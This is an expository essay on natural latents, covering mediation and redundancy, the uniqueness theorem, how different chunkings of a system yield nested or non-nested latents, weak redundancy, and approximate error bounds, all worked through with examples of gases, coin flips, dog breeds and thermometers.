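# Which Natural Latent Does a Human Concept Name? Choosing Among Levels of Detail

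## What is a natural latent, and in what sense is it unique?

A natural latent is a variable that captures all the information that several parts of a system share, and nothing else. The usual example is the temperature of a gas. Two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium share a temperature but almost no molecular detail, so someone who knows the temperature learns practically nothing more about one region by inspecting the other. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who publish on the forum LessWrong, developed the idea as a way to translate concepts between minds that may work very differently, such as people from different cultures, scientists before and after a change of theory, or humans and AI systems. Its main attraction is a uniqueness theorem, which states that for a fixed division of a system into parts, any two natural latents carry the same information.

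### Rival models with equal predictions

The difficulty behind the idea is an old one in philosophy, and W. V. O. Quine gave a well-known version of it in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975). If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a scientific theory, every prediction stays the same, because neither word occurs in reports of what people observe. Yet the original and swapped versions contradict each other, since one affirms about "electrons" what the other denies.

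Quine thought the ordinary reaction was right, and that the two texts express one theory in different words. *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination* (Adeel, 2015) describes the test he proposed. Two formulations express the same theory if they have the same observable consequences and if one can be made logically equivalent to the other by rewriting its predicates. Quine called such a rewriting a "reconstrual of predicates".

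A worse case would be two theories that agree on every observation but that no rewriting can reconcile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* distinguishes this case from mere respelling, which has no philosophical weight. Quine left open whether our best overall theory must have such rivals. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, has since proved that a very large class of theories do have them, namely all consistent theories that postulate infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list.

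Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from this problem and look for exceptions to it. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models make the same predictions but may have quite different inner variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice's variable can be computed from Bob's. This is a much weaker requirement than Quine's, which concerned whole theories. A function from one variable to the other may exist for one concept even where the rest of the two models do not match.

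Wentworth and Lorell have some reason to expect success. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which is far too little information to pick one referent out of everything the word could conceivably mean, so most of the narrowing must happen before they hear it. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. This evidence makes it likely that minds often converge, but it doesn't provide the guarantee Wentworth and Lorell want that they will converge on any particular concept.

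### Observables, latents and entropy

Observables are the variables that both agents make predictions about. For a gas, they might be the positions and velocities of the molecules. We can group these by region, letting X1 be the complete state of the molecules in one region and X2 the complete state of those in another region some distance away. A chunk is a group of observables treated as one part, such as X1 or X2. A chunking is a choice of which observables to include and how to group them.

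A latent is an unobserved variable that a model adds to explain the observables. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, formally defines a latent as any rule that gives the probability of each value of the new variable for each state of the observables. Adding a latent does not change the probabilities of the observables. Alice and Bob therefore have a probabilistic form of Quine's freedom, since they can pick entirely different rules and still make the same predictions about the observables.

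To compare latents one needs a measure of information. The entropy of a variable A is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(A) = −Σ P[a] · log₂ P[a]

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3. H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once one knows B. If H(A|B) = 0, B determines A, since each value of B leaves only one possible value of A. The mutual information, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), is the number of bits that A and B share.

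As a simplified numerical example, suppose a gas is equally likely to have any of eight temperatures (15°C, 25°C and so on up to 85°C), the state of either region reveals the temperature exactly, and the regions are otherwise unrelated. Then the temperature has an entropy of 3 bits, and X1 and X2 share only those 3 bits.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent M mediates between the chunks if they are independent given its value:

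P[X1, X2 | M] = P[X1 | M] · P[X2 | M]

Such a latent is a mediator. In terms of information, I(X1; X2 | M) = 0, so the chunks share no information beyond what M supplies. Temperature is a mediator for the gas. A hot left region is strong evidence of a hot right region until someone measures the temperature, after which the left region gives no further evidence about the right. In a real gas this holds only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell expect it to because chaos scrambles the detailed relation between regions that are not too close together.

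A latent R is redundant over the chunks if any one of them is enough to work out its value:

H(R | X1) = 0 and H(R | X2) = 0

Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a redund. Their example is a photograph of a bicycle cut into small patches. Insofar as each patch shows the paint, you can tell the bicycle's colour from any one of them. Temperature is a redund for the gas because measuring any moderately large region gives a precise estimate of it.

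A natural latent is a latent that is both a mediator and a redund over a given chunking. Temperature qualifies, and two near misses from *Natural Latents: The Math* show why the definition needs both conditions. The first is a bit recording whether the gas is above 50°C. Either region reveals this bit, so it is a redund. It is not a mediator, because "above 50°C" leaves four possible temperatures in the simplified gas, and the left region would still show which of the four to expect on the right. The second is the temperature together with the roll of an unrelated die. This pair is a mediator because it includes the temperature, but it is not a redund because the gas doesn't reveal the roll.

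| Latent | Bits the regions still share once one knows it | Bits of it that one region leaves unknown | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 0 | natural latent |
| "Above 50°C" | 2 | 0 | redund only |
| Temperature and a die roll | 0 | about 2.6 | mediator only |
| The die roll alone | 3 | about 2.6 | neither |

A mediator can contain too much information to be a natural latent, and a redund can contain too little. X1 itself, the complete state of the left region, is an extreme mediator that will matter later. It is a mediator because once someone knows X1, nothing in it is still uncertain, so nothing in it can vary with X2.

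### Why a mediator determines every redund

The central theorem is that if M is a mediator and R is a redund over the same chunks, then M determines R.

To prove that M determines R for two chunks, suppose you know the value of M but have seen neither chunk. By mediation, seeing the first chunk can't change what you expect of the second. But you would learn the value of R from the first chunk, and R is also a feature of the second. If you were unsure of R, you would therefore learn something about the second chunk by seeing the first, which mediation rules out. So you can't be unsure of R once you know M.

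The same argument in symbols starts from the fact that a redund is a function of each chunk, so that R = f1(X1) = f2(X2):

H(R | M) = I(f1(X1); f2(X2) | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) = 0

The first equality holds because f1(X1) and f2(X2) are the same variable, and a variable shares all its entropy with itself. The inequality holds because features of the chunks cannot share more information than the chunks do. With more than two chunks, the argument applies to any two of them, since a variable that mediates between all the chunks also mediates between each pair. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, in which small failures of the two conditions cause only a limited failure in the conclusion.

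Three consequences follow almost at once, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* derives them in a few lines. Let N be a natural latent.

- N is a redund, so every mediator determines it. This makes N the smallest mediator: anything that explains the connection between the chunks must contain at least what N contains.
- N is a mediator, so it determines every redund. This makes N the largest redund: anything one can read off each chunk separately is already in N.
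- If a second latent is natural over the same chunks, each of the two determines the other. They are equivalent latents.

A natural latent is unique up to equivalence, meaning that any two natural latents over the same regions contain the same information. For example, Alice may keep the temperature in degrees Celsius while Bob keeps the average energy of a molecule, and each can work out the other's value from their own. Quine's swap of "electron" and "molecule" is also harmless, because it changes only the labels. But "above 50°C" is not equivalent to the temperature, since knowing that the temperature is above 50°C doesn't tell you what it is. By the theorem, at most one of them can be natural over the two regions.

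### When a natural latent exists

Uniqueness means that a system has at most one natural latent, and many systems have none. Information theorists studied mediators and redunds long before the term "natural latent" existed. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) gives both of the older definitions. Wyner's common information is the least information about X1 and X2 that a mediator can carry. Gács and Körner's common information is the greatest entropy that a redund can have.

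A largest redund always exists in the exact case. We find it by linking each state of the first chunk to every state of the second that can occur with it. The states fall into clusters with no links between them, and the state of either chunk determines the cluster. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) shows that every other redund is a function of this cluster label, so the largest redund is unique up to renaming. The simplified gas has eight clusters, one for each temperature.

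The label may still fail to mediate. Let X1 be a fair coin flip and X2 a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. All four combinations can occur, so there is only one cluster and its label carries no information, yet the two variables share about 0.53 bits of mutual information. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) states that the entropy of the label never exceeds the mutual information, and that the two are equal exactly when the label mediates. An exact natural latent exists in exactly those cases. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same condition as chunks that are independent given the value of a constraint that always holds between them.

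Few real systems meet that standard, so most interesting natural latents are approximate. Even an approximate natural latent requires enough data in each chunk. If each of two chunks is a single flip of the same coin of unknown bias, there is no good natural latent, because one flip gives too little information about the bias. If each chunk has a thousand flips, the bias, to reasonable precision, is close to a natural latent.

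The older post *Natural Latents: The Math* used a looser definition of redundancy, under which a latent could include random noise, such as the unrelated die roll, and still count as natural. The difference matters little for exact latents, since the noise can always be removed. For approximate latents the question stayed open until 2026, when Lorell published a computer-checked proof in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. It shows that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, a noise-free one also exists and satisfies the stricter definition with errors at most a constant factor larger.

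### Translation between two agents

To apply the theorem, suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X1 and X2, and each has a latent that mediates between X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell require mediation on the grounds that a good generative model should explain all the interactions between the things it models. Alice wants a guarantee, without knowing what Bob's latent is, that hers is a function of it.

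If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's is guaranteed to determine it, because Bob's latent is a mediator and every mediator determines a natural latent. This holds even if Bob has no concept of temperature. He might explain the match between the two regions by tracking every molecule in the gas between them, and his account would still determine the temperature, since without that information he could not explain why the regions agree. The guarantee doesn't apply in reverse, because nobody could reconstruct Bob's molecules from Alice's thermometer reading. For translation both ways, Bob's latent has to be natural too.

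Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. The proof uses the extreme mediator described above. Bob could choose X1 itself as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of X1 if it is to be a function of whatever latent he chooses. He could also choose X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 too. This makes it a redund, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural.

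This half of the result depends on which explanations Bob is allowed to use. Memorising the left half of the gas is a poor way to explain it, and if Bob were limited to more sensible explanations, some latents that are not natural might also translate. Wentworth and Lorell accept this when they call their conditions the most general ones "absent further constraints".

Uniqueness also depends on requiring Alice's own latent to mediate, which means accounting for everything the two regions share. Without this requirement, the bit "above 50°C" translates just as safely as the temperature does, because Bob's mediator determines every redund, however coarse. Guaranteed translation is therefore no reason to prefer the full temperature to a coarser summary, but the mediation requirement is. A thermometer reading meets that requirement, while an everyday word like "hot" does not, even though two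 speakers may understand each other perfectly when they use it.

### What the theorem takes as given

Uniqueness holds relative to three things that the agents must have in common before the theorem applies.

Alice and Bob need to compare latents over the same observables and agree about those observables, though they may disagree about other parts of the world.

The agents need to break the observables into the same chunks, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that they can agree on a way to do this. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture chunks that are separate in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require this. The choice of chunks affects which variables count as redunds in the sense defined above. Suppose a die of unknown bias is rolled 1,000 times. If each roll is its own chunk, no chunk reveals the bias, so the bias is nowhere near a redund. If the rolls are grouped into two batches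 of 500, each batch gives a good estimate of the bias.

They also need the same predictive distribution, meaning the same probabilities for everything they might observe. For a gas in a fixed container, Wentworth and Lorell name temperature as the natural latent, whereas *Natural Latents: The Math* gives both temperature and pressure. The two answers are compatible. Someone who knows the volume and amount of an ideal gas can calculate its pressure from its temperature, but otherwise the pressure is a second shared quantity to learn, even if the molecules are in exactly the same state.

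Of these three assumptions, the shared predictive distribution is the easiest to defend, because two agents who predict differently can run an experiment to see who is right. Experiments do not settle a disagreement about chunking in the same way, because Alice and Bob could agree on the probability of every possible observation and still divide the gas, or the die rolls, into different parts without either being wrong.

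Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist and use words for those latents. They add that the agents must still work out "which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world". Suppose Alice uses a word that Bob has never heard. For any one chunking, there is at most one natural latent, up to relabelling, that she could mean. But Bob does not know which chunking she has in mind, so if different chunkings of the same system lead to different natural latents, he has more than one candidate.

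## How can one system have several natural latents, one inside another?

Dividing one system into different chunks can lead to different natural latents, even in simple physics. Wentworth's example starts with a gas in a cylinder whose piston is free to move. Because the volume can change, the temperature alone doesn't fix the pressure, so the natural latent over distant regions of the gas is the pair (pressure, temperature). The density follows from these two by the ideal gas law, so it adds no information.

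Now let this piston push against a second piston of the same radius, which holds in a gas of a different temperature and density. The pistons move until the two pressures are equal. The temperatures, T1 and T2, can still differ, and we can assume that neither gives any information about the other. This apparatus has at least three natural latents:

- If the chunks are the two whole gases, they share only the pressure, so the pressure alone is natural.
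- If the chunks are two distant regions of the first gas, the pressure together with T1 is natural.
- If the chunks are two distant regions of the second gas, the pressure together with T2 is natural.

The pressure and the pair (pressure, T1) are nested latents, because one can compute the pressure from the pair but not the pair from the pressure. The pairs (pressure, T1) and (pressure, T2) are not nested, because one cannot compute either temperature from the other. This does not conflict with the uniqueness theorem, which covers one chunking at a time. However, a new word that Alice uses for the apparatus could refer to the pressure alone or to either pair.

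### Seven ways to split four observables

A version with bits makes it possible to check every case. Let P, A and B be independent fair coin flips. P plays the part of the pressure, A the temperature of the first gas and B the temperature of the second. There are four observables, two regions from each gas:

- X1 and X2 each contain P, A and some private noise.
- X3 and X4 each contain P, B and some private noise.

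The private noise stands for molecular detail, and each region's noise is independent of everything else.

There are seven ways to split four observables into two chunks. For each split, the natural latent consists of whichever of the bits P, A and B appear in both chunks. These bits are a redund because they can be read from either chunk. They are also a mediator because, given these bits, what remains in one chunk is independent of what remains in the other.

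| Split into two chunks | Natural latent | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| X1X2 / X3X4 | P | 1 bit |
| X1X3 / X2X4 | P, A, B | 3 bits |
| X1X4 / X2X3 | P, A, B | 3 bits |
| X1 / X2X3X4 | P, A | 2 bits |
| X2 / X1X3X4 | P, A | 2 bits |
| X3 / X1X2X4 | P, B | 2 bits |
| X4 / X1X2X3 | P, B | 2 bits |

The seven splits give four different latents, with exactly one for each split. The coarsest, P, is a function of each of the others, and the finest, (P, A, B), determines all the others. (P, A) and (P, B) lie between them, and neither determines the other. To get the finest latent, each chunk has to include a region from both gases. The definition of a natural latent allows such chunks, though they would be odd to pick out in a laboratory.

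If we treat the four observables as four separate chunks, there is no natural latent. X1 and X3 have only P in common, so the largest redund is P, with 1 bit. To make X1 independent of X2, a mediator must determine P and A, because (P, A) is natural over those two chunks. It must also determine P and B, to make X3 independent of X4. The smallest mediator is therefore (P, A, B), with 3 bits. A natural latent must be both the largest redund and the smallest mediator, but here these differ by 2 bits.

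### Dropping and merging chunks

Most changes of chunking are less disruptive than the ones in the table. If N is a natural latent over a set of chunks and we drop or merge some of them, N is still a natural latent over the resulting chunks, as long as there are at least two.

If we drop some chunks, N is still a natural latent because the remaining chunks are still independent given N, and each still determines N. If we instead merge two chunks, the combined chunk is independent of the others given N because the original chunks were all mutually independent given N. It also determines N, because either half does so alone. At least two chunks must remain because a single chunk has nothing to be independent of. Mediation would then hold trivially, every function of the chunk would count as natural, and the natural latent would no longer be unique.

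The result also holds for approximate natural latents, with no increase in error. A merged chunk contains at least as much information about N as each of its parts, and independence among fewer or larger chunks is a weaker condition than independence among the original ones.

If two chunkings both come from a finer one by dropping and merging chunks, and the finer one has a natural latent, then both have that same natural latent. It is natural over each of them by the result just proved, and by uniqueness neither can have a different one.

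This explains why the choice of chunks seems to matter so little for a single gas at equilibrium. The temperature is approximately natural over, say, ten distant regions of such a gas. Alice might compare the first region with the second, while Bob compares the first five with the last five. Both choices come from the same ten regions, so both lead to the temperature, and Alice and Bob don't need to know which regions the other had in mind. Wentworth expects that many ways of picking well-separated chunks will usually give approximately the same latent.

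It follows that if two chunkings have different natural latents, no finer chunking from which both derive can have one. In the bit example, X1X2 / X3X4 has the natural latent P, and X1X3 / X2X4 has (P, A, B). Both come from merging the four separate observables, so the four have no natural latent. This second proof doesn't require calculating redunds or mediators. The same argument rules out a natural latent for any split of the four observables into three chunks. For instance, X1X2 / X3 / X4 can be merged into X1X2 / X3X4, which has the natural latent P, or into X1X2X3 / X4, which has (P, B).

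Adding a chunk either leaves the natural latent unchanged or destroys it. The natural latent over X1 and X2 is (P, A). If we add X3 as a third chunk, there is no natural latent, because the three chunks have only P in common and P does not account for everything X1 and X2 share. To get P, we have to merge X1 and X2 into one chunk, so that what they share with each other no longer needs explaining.

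### When one latent contains another

If N is a natural latent over some set of chunks, it determines any variable R that one can work out from each of those chunks alone, because a mediator determines every redund over the same chunks. R may itself be the natural latent of a completely different chunking, in which case it is nested inside N.

Conversely, if R is a function of N, one can work out R from each chunk by first working out N. So one natural latent is a function of another exactly when it can be worked out from each of the other's chunks. When the chunks are two regions of the first gas, the pressure passes this test because it can be worked out from either region. The pair (pressure, T2) fails because T2 can't be worked out from any region of the first gas.

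Suppose we add observables to some chunks without changing the number of chunks. Each enlarged chunk still reveals the old natural latent, so if the enlarged chunks have a natural latent too, the old one is a function of it. The change can therefore add detail but can't remove any. For example, X1 and X3 on their own have the natural latent P. If we add X4 to the chunk containing X1, and X2 to the chunk containing X3, the natural latent becomes (P, A, B).

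Chunkings that are not related in this way can have latents that do not nest. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, an essay on how a learning system might find hierarchies of concepts, describes six people who live in one city. Three work for the same company and three belong to the same political movement, with one person in both groups and one in neither. Each employee carries information about the state of the company, and each member of the movement carries information about the state of the movement. Both groups also reflect the state of the city, but the company and the movement may have little to do with each other. The latents over the employees and over the members then have the city in common, but neither contains the other, even though one person belongs to both groups.

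A wooden chair gives two latents with even less in common. Someone who knows the chair's shape can work out the position and orientation of the whole from any one part, so position and orientation together are approximately natural over the chair's parts at a given moment. The shape is approximately natural over the chair at different times, if people move it between observations. Someone who knows only the shape can't work out where the chair is now. Wentworth suggests that having both latents is part of what makes a chair a single rigid object.

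The levels of detail in a system need not be ordered from coarse to fine. An extreme case uses only three bits. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 be 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two of these bits determine the third. If we merge X1 and X2 and compare them with X3, the natural latent is X3, because the merged chunk determines it. If we merge X1 and X3 instead, the natural latent is X2, and if we merge X2 and X3, it is X1. Each chunking gives a different 1-bit latent, and knowing one of these latents gives no information about either of the others.

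Background knowledge can also change which latent is natural, even when the chunks stay the same. The natural latent over X1 and X2 is (P, A), but for someone who already knows P, it is A alone. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* generalizes this by separating shared information into non-overlapping pieces. Each piece is natural over suitable variables that contain it, given the other pieces those variables share. A single model could hold P, A and B as separate pieces of this kind. According to the essay, however, a piece on its own may have no clear meaning. In a list of a toy shop's stock, what separates "toy" from "product" is a correction to the idea of a product, which may make little sense to someone who lacks that idea.

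### How much each chunk reveals

Merging preserves a natural latent that already exists, and it can also create one where there was none. For example, suppose each of three flips of the coin of unknown bias is its own chunk. A redund must be a function of each single flip, so it either repeats the flip or is constant. It can't repeat the first flip, because the second flip does not determine the first. A constant does not mediate, because the flips are correlated. If every bias is equally likely in advance, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3. The three flips therefore have no natural latent.

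Two batches of 500 flips of the same coin approximately have a natural latent, the coin's bias, because each batch gives the bias to within a few percentage points. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two batches share about 3.4 bits of information, while two single flips share only about 0.08 bits.

How we form the batches makes little difference. One person might compare the first 500 flips with the last 500, and another might compare the odd-numbered flips with the even-numbered ones. Both divisions combine the same four batches of 250, which are the odd and even flips within each half. The bias is approximately a natural latent over those four batches, so both people find it.

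Coarser facts about the coin are nested inside its bias, meaning that the bias approximately determines them. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of the median of 1,000 flips, which is the side that came up more often. After seeing one batch of 1,000 flips, someone has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of another batch, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Either batch alone therefore approximately determines that median, which makes it an approximate redund. Their theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

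The Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, behaves similarly. It is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. If each tiny magnet is its own chunk, no suitable latent accounts for the interactions between neighbours. If the chunks are large blocks some distance apart, the natural latent depends on how strong the tendency to line up is. When it is strong, most of the tiny magnets point the same way, and this common direction is the natural latent. When it is weak, distant blocks are nearly independent, so the natural latent is empty.

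In all these cases the latent can contain only what each chunk reveals. A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples depending on the temperature of a room. The temperature mediates between the mirror and the skin, but neither reveals its value. If both change at the same temperature, the natural latent is a single bit recording which side of that temperature the room is on. If we add a thermometer to each chunk, the natural latent becomes the temperature itself, to the precision of the thermometers. If there are no thermometers and the mirror and the skin change at different temperatures, there is no exact natural latent, because neither reliably indicates the state of the other.

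### What two samples of dogs share

Everyday categories combine these effects. To find what summarises the information that dogs share, Wentworth first treats each dog as a chunk. This fails for the same reason as the single coin flips, since dogs usually have four legs but any particular dog may have three. He then takes two large random samples of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs each, without sorting them by breed. Either sample gives a good estimate of the statistical properties of dogs, and the two are approximately independent given those properties.

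Sorting by breed leads to other latents. Let X1 and X2 now be two large samples of Dalmatians, and X3 and X4 two large samples of poodles. P stands for facts that hold for both breeds, such as a dog's normal body temperature. A stands for facts peculiar to Dalmatians, such as how often they are born deaf, and B for facts peculiar to poodles. The table of seven splits then applies with little change:

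- Two samples of Dalmatians share P and A, which is everything one can learn about the breed from a large sample.
- A sample of Dalmatians and a sample of poodles share only P, what is common to both breeds.
- Two samples that each mix Dalmatians with poodles share P, A and B.

The phrase "what dogs are like in general" could therefore mean at least two things. It could mean what every breed has in common, which is the coarsest latent here, or the statistics of the whole dog population, which is the finest. The average weight of all dogs is one of the population statistics, because one can calculate it from each breed's average weight and population, but it isn't something every breed has in common, because nobody could learn it by studying Dalmatians alone.

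With Wentworth's random samples, the latent is the population statistics. He acknowledges that this makes it very large, since the consensus genome of the species alone is about 1.2 gigabytes. No one who uses the word "dog" knows all of that. On his account, people can still build their model of the world around such a latent while knowing little of its value. They can treat dogs as roughly independent given some set of general facts, most of which they have yet to learn. He says it is an open question why people would organise their thinking this way.

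A narrower chunking does not always give a latent that contains the broader one. Nearly every cell of a dog carries that dog's genome, so the genome is close to a natural latent over large groups of its cells. But population statistics, such as the average weight of dogs or the proportion that are deaf, are not a function of one dog's genome, so they fail the test for nesting even though the dog is a member of the population.

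### A weaker form of redundancy

Some accounts of natural latents avoid batches by relaxing the redundancy condition. Under the ordinary condition, often called strong redundancy, each chunk must determine the latent. Under weak redundancy, one must be able to work out the latent from all the chunks but one, whichever chunk is missing:

H(R | all chunks except Xi) = 0 for every i

Strong and weak redundancy are the same condition when there are two chunks, but they can differ a great deal when there are more. Strong redundancy over single dogs allows only facts that every dog displays. Weak redundancy also allows statistics, because leaving one dog out of a large population hardly changes the population's averages.

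In the four-chunk example, weak redundancy selects (P, A, B). If X1 is missing, X2 still supplies P and A, and X3 supplies B. All three can likewise be recovered if any other single observable is missing. Since (P, A, B) is also a mediator, the four separate chunks have a weak natural latent even though they have no strong one.

A weak natural latent is also unique for its chunking. If M is a mediator and R is weakly redundant, then M determines R. With M fixed, the chunks are independent, so any possible state of one chunk can occur with any possible state of the others. We can therefore get from any possible state of the whole system to any other by changing one chunk at a time. No single change affects R, because the remaining chunks determine it, so R has the same value in all these states. As before, any two weak natural latents over the same chunks therefore determine each other.

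Weak redundancy would thus settle the choice for the four separate regions, but it doesn't rule out the other latents, because a weak natural latent may stop being natural when regions are merged. If we merge X1 with X2 and X3 with X4, leaving out either merged chunk loses A or B, so the latent is P again. The pressure is therefore still a natural latent for someone who cares about the two gases as wholes, even though the separate regions now have a different one.

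Weak redundancy also tends to produce detailed latents. One commenter on LessWrong objected that it would load the concept "human" with information about every subgroup of people, because that information survives the removal of any one person. The commenter thought the result looked nothing like the ordinary concept. Mediation requires the subgroup information too, because two people from the same subgroup resemble each other in ways that facts common to all humans do not explain, and the latent has to account for that resemblance to make them independent. The example with bits supports the objection, since the weak natural latent over the four observables is the finest of the four candidates.

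Wentworth and Lorell's guaranteed bound on the error also grows with the number of chunks. They note that any 999 of 1,000 die rolls give approximately the same estimate of the die's bias, but they expect much better bounds from two batches of 500 rolls.

Another option is to look for a condition between strong and weak redundancy. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* points out that one cannot tell from any single atom whether it is part of a dog, so strong redundancy over atoms is too strict. Wentworth agrees, and adds that weak redundancy is too lax, because one could remove far more than a single atom and still recognise the dog. He would prefer something like the ability to recognise a dog from most random selections of 2% of its atoms. The simplest version of that idea fails, because information can be encoded so that any 2% of the parts are enough to recover it, but smaller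 selections reveal nothing about it.

An intermediate threshold doesn't always give an intermediate level of detail either. In the four-chunk example, having any one observable guarantees only that we can recover P. Having any two guarantees no more than that, because they might be X1 and X2, which lack B, or X3 and X4, which lack A. Any three are enough to recover (P, A, B). No threshold of this kind selects (P, A), because a threshold applies equally to all four observables, and (P, A) concerns only the first gas.

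### Splitting the observables themselves

So far we have regrouped whole observables, but we can also split each one into parts. An example comes from a LessWrong exchange about the mathematics of natural latents. Someone takes one donut a day from each of three boxes. Each donut is big or small, and vanilla or chocolate. All three boxes have the same proportion of big donuts, but only boxes 1 and 2 have the same proportion of vanilla donuts. One participant asked whether this extra similarity between boxes 1 and 2 means that there is no natural latent, even though all three boxes share the same size ratio.

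If each box supplies enough donuts to estimate its proportions, and the flavours in box 3 are unrelated to those in boxes 1 and 2, then the three boxes have no natural latent, because their largest redund differs from their smallest mediator. The largest redund is the size ratio. The smallest mediator is the size ratio together with the flavour ratio of boxes 1 and 2.

One reply proposed treating the size and flavour of each donut as separate observables. If we look only at sizes, the size ratio is natural over all three boxes. If we look only at flavours, there is still no natural latent over all three, although boxes 1 and 2 share one. Merging boxes 1 and 2 into a single chunk also makes the size ratio natural, without separating size from flavour. So we can get the same latent either by ignoring a feature of the observables or by regrouping them.

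Splitting gives Alice and Bob much more freedom than regrouping does, which is a danger, according to the reply. A good method should find the concept "tree" when given 1,000 trees, but nothing when given 200 each of trees, car tyres, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. Yet almost everything is at least slightly correlated with everything else, so anyone free to choose which features to keep could probably find one that even this collection shares.

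The reply suggested measuring how much of the original information the kept features contain, and rejecting a latent if they contain too little. That would rule out many contrived cases, but it could also rule out good ones. Suppose we keep only a pressure reading from each of the four regions in the two cylinders. The pressure is then natural over the four separate regions, which we could not achieve by regrouping whole regions. But a pressure reading contains only a tiny fraction of the molecular detail in a region of gas, so the rule would probably reject this latent.

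## How much detail should a latent keep when the conditions hold only approximately?

A single chunking can allow several approximately natural latents with different amounts of detail, because real systems meet the two conditions only to within some tolerance. For example, the temperature of a gas can be estimated from either of two regions, but only to limited precision. A latent that records the temperature to more decimal places explains more of the agreement between the regions, but more of it remains uncertain when only one region is known.

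### Measuring the errors

Wentworth and Lorell measure both kinds of failure in bits. For two chunks, the mediation error of a latent is I(X1; X2 | latent), the information that the chunks still share once one knows the latent. Its redundancy errors are H(latent | X1) and H(latent | X2), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one chunk. The tolerance is the largest error we accept while still calling the latent approximately natural. In these terms, the theorem that a mediator M determines every redund R becomes:

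H(R | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2)

If two latents are both natural to within a tolerance of ε bits, each leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other.

The median of 1,000 coin flips illustrates the bound. When every bias is equally likely, one batch of flips leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of another, a figure that Wentworth and Lorell check with a rough estimate. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of the possible biases lie that close to one half. The median has about 1 bit of uncertainty for those coins and is nearly certain for the rest, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

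The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias has no mediation error. Allowing 0.058 bits of redundancy error for each batch gives the bound of about 0.12 bits on the uncertainty about the median given the bias. This bound is loose. A batch determines its own median exactly, so only the other batch contributes an error, and the bound can be reduced to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, because the true bias predicts a batch better than another batch does.

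The median has only two values, so nobody has to decide how precisely to state it, but the bias is continuous, and no finite batch determines it exactly.

### Two thermometers

Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of s = 0.1°C. All temperatures are equally likely beforehand. The exact temperature is a perfect mediator between the readings, but neither reading determines it exactly. We can make a less precise latent by adding our own random error, with standard deviation t, to the exact temperature.

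No measurement could reveal the random error we added, so H(latent | X1) is no longer a sensible measure of redundancy. We can instead use I(latent; X2 | X1), which is how much the second reading adds to what the first already reveals about the latent. The errors are then:

mediation error = −½ log₂(1 − r²), where r = t² / (s² + t²)

redundancy error = ½ log₂[(s² + t²) / (½s² + t²)]

Here r is the correlation between the readings that remains once one knows the latent.

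| Blur added to the temperature | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05°C (t = s/2) | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 0.1°C (t = s) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.2°C (t = 2s) | 0.74 | 0.08 |

The half bit in the top row arises because a second reading halves the variance of the best estimate of the temperature, which adds half a bit of information. This holds however good the thermometers are, because the errors depend only on the ratio of t to s.

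*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates the smallest possible redundancy error for each mediation error when two measurements are normally distributed. If ρ is the correlation between the measurements, the minimum is ½ log₂[(1 + ρ) / (1 + r)]. The latents in the table reach this minimum as ρ approaches 1, the limit that a flat prior represents, so no other latent does better. No latent over two such thermometers can therefore have both errors below about 0.21 bits. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the thermometers would have no natural latent.

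The same post derives a rule that holds for any latent over any two chunks, whatever their distribution:

sum of the two redundancy errors = I(latent; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + mediation error

Therefore, if a latent keeps detail that one chunk alone can't reveal, either that detail goes beyond what the chunks share or the latent leaves some shared information unexplained. The half bit also appears outside the normal distribution. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of the same biased die, adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate, so her run alone again leaves out about half a bit of what both runs reveal about the bias.

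### When the choice of precision matters little

Suppose the temperature varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10°C. The two readings then share about 6.1 bits of information. The latent with a blur of 0.05°C contains about 6.9 bits of information about the readings, and the one with a blur of 0.2°C contains about 5.6 bits. If Alice uses one of these latents and Bob uses the other, their latents differ by only 1.3 bits.

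With thermometers ten times as accurate, the readings would share about 9.5 bits. The difference between the latents would stay at 1.3 bits if we reduced their blur in proportion. The freedom in choosing a latent is therefore small when measurements share many bits, because it affects only the last digit or so of the shared quantity.

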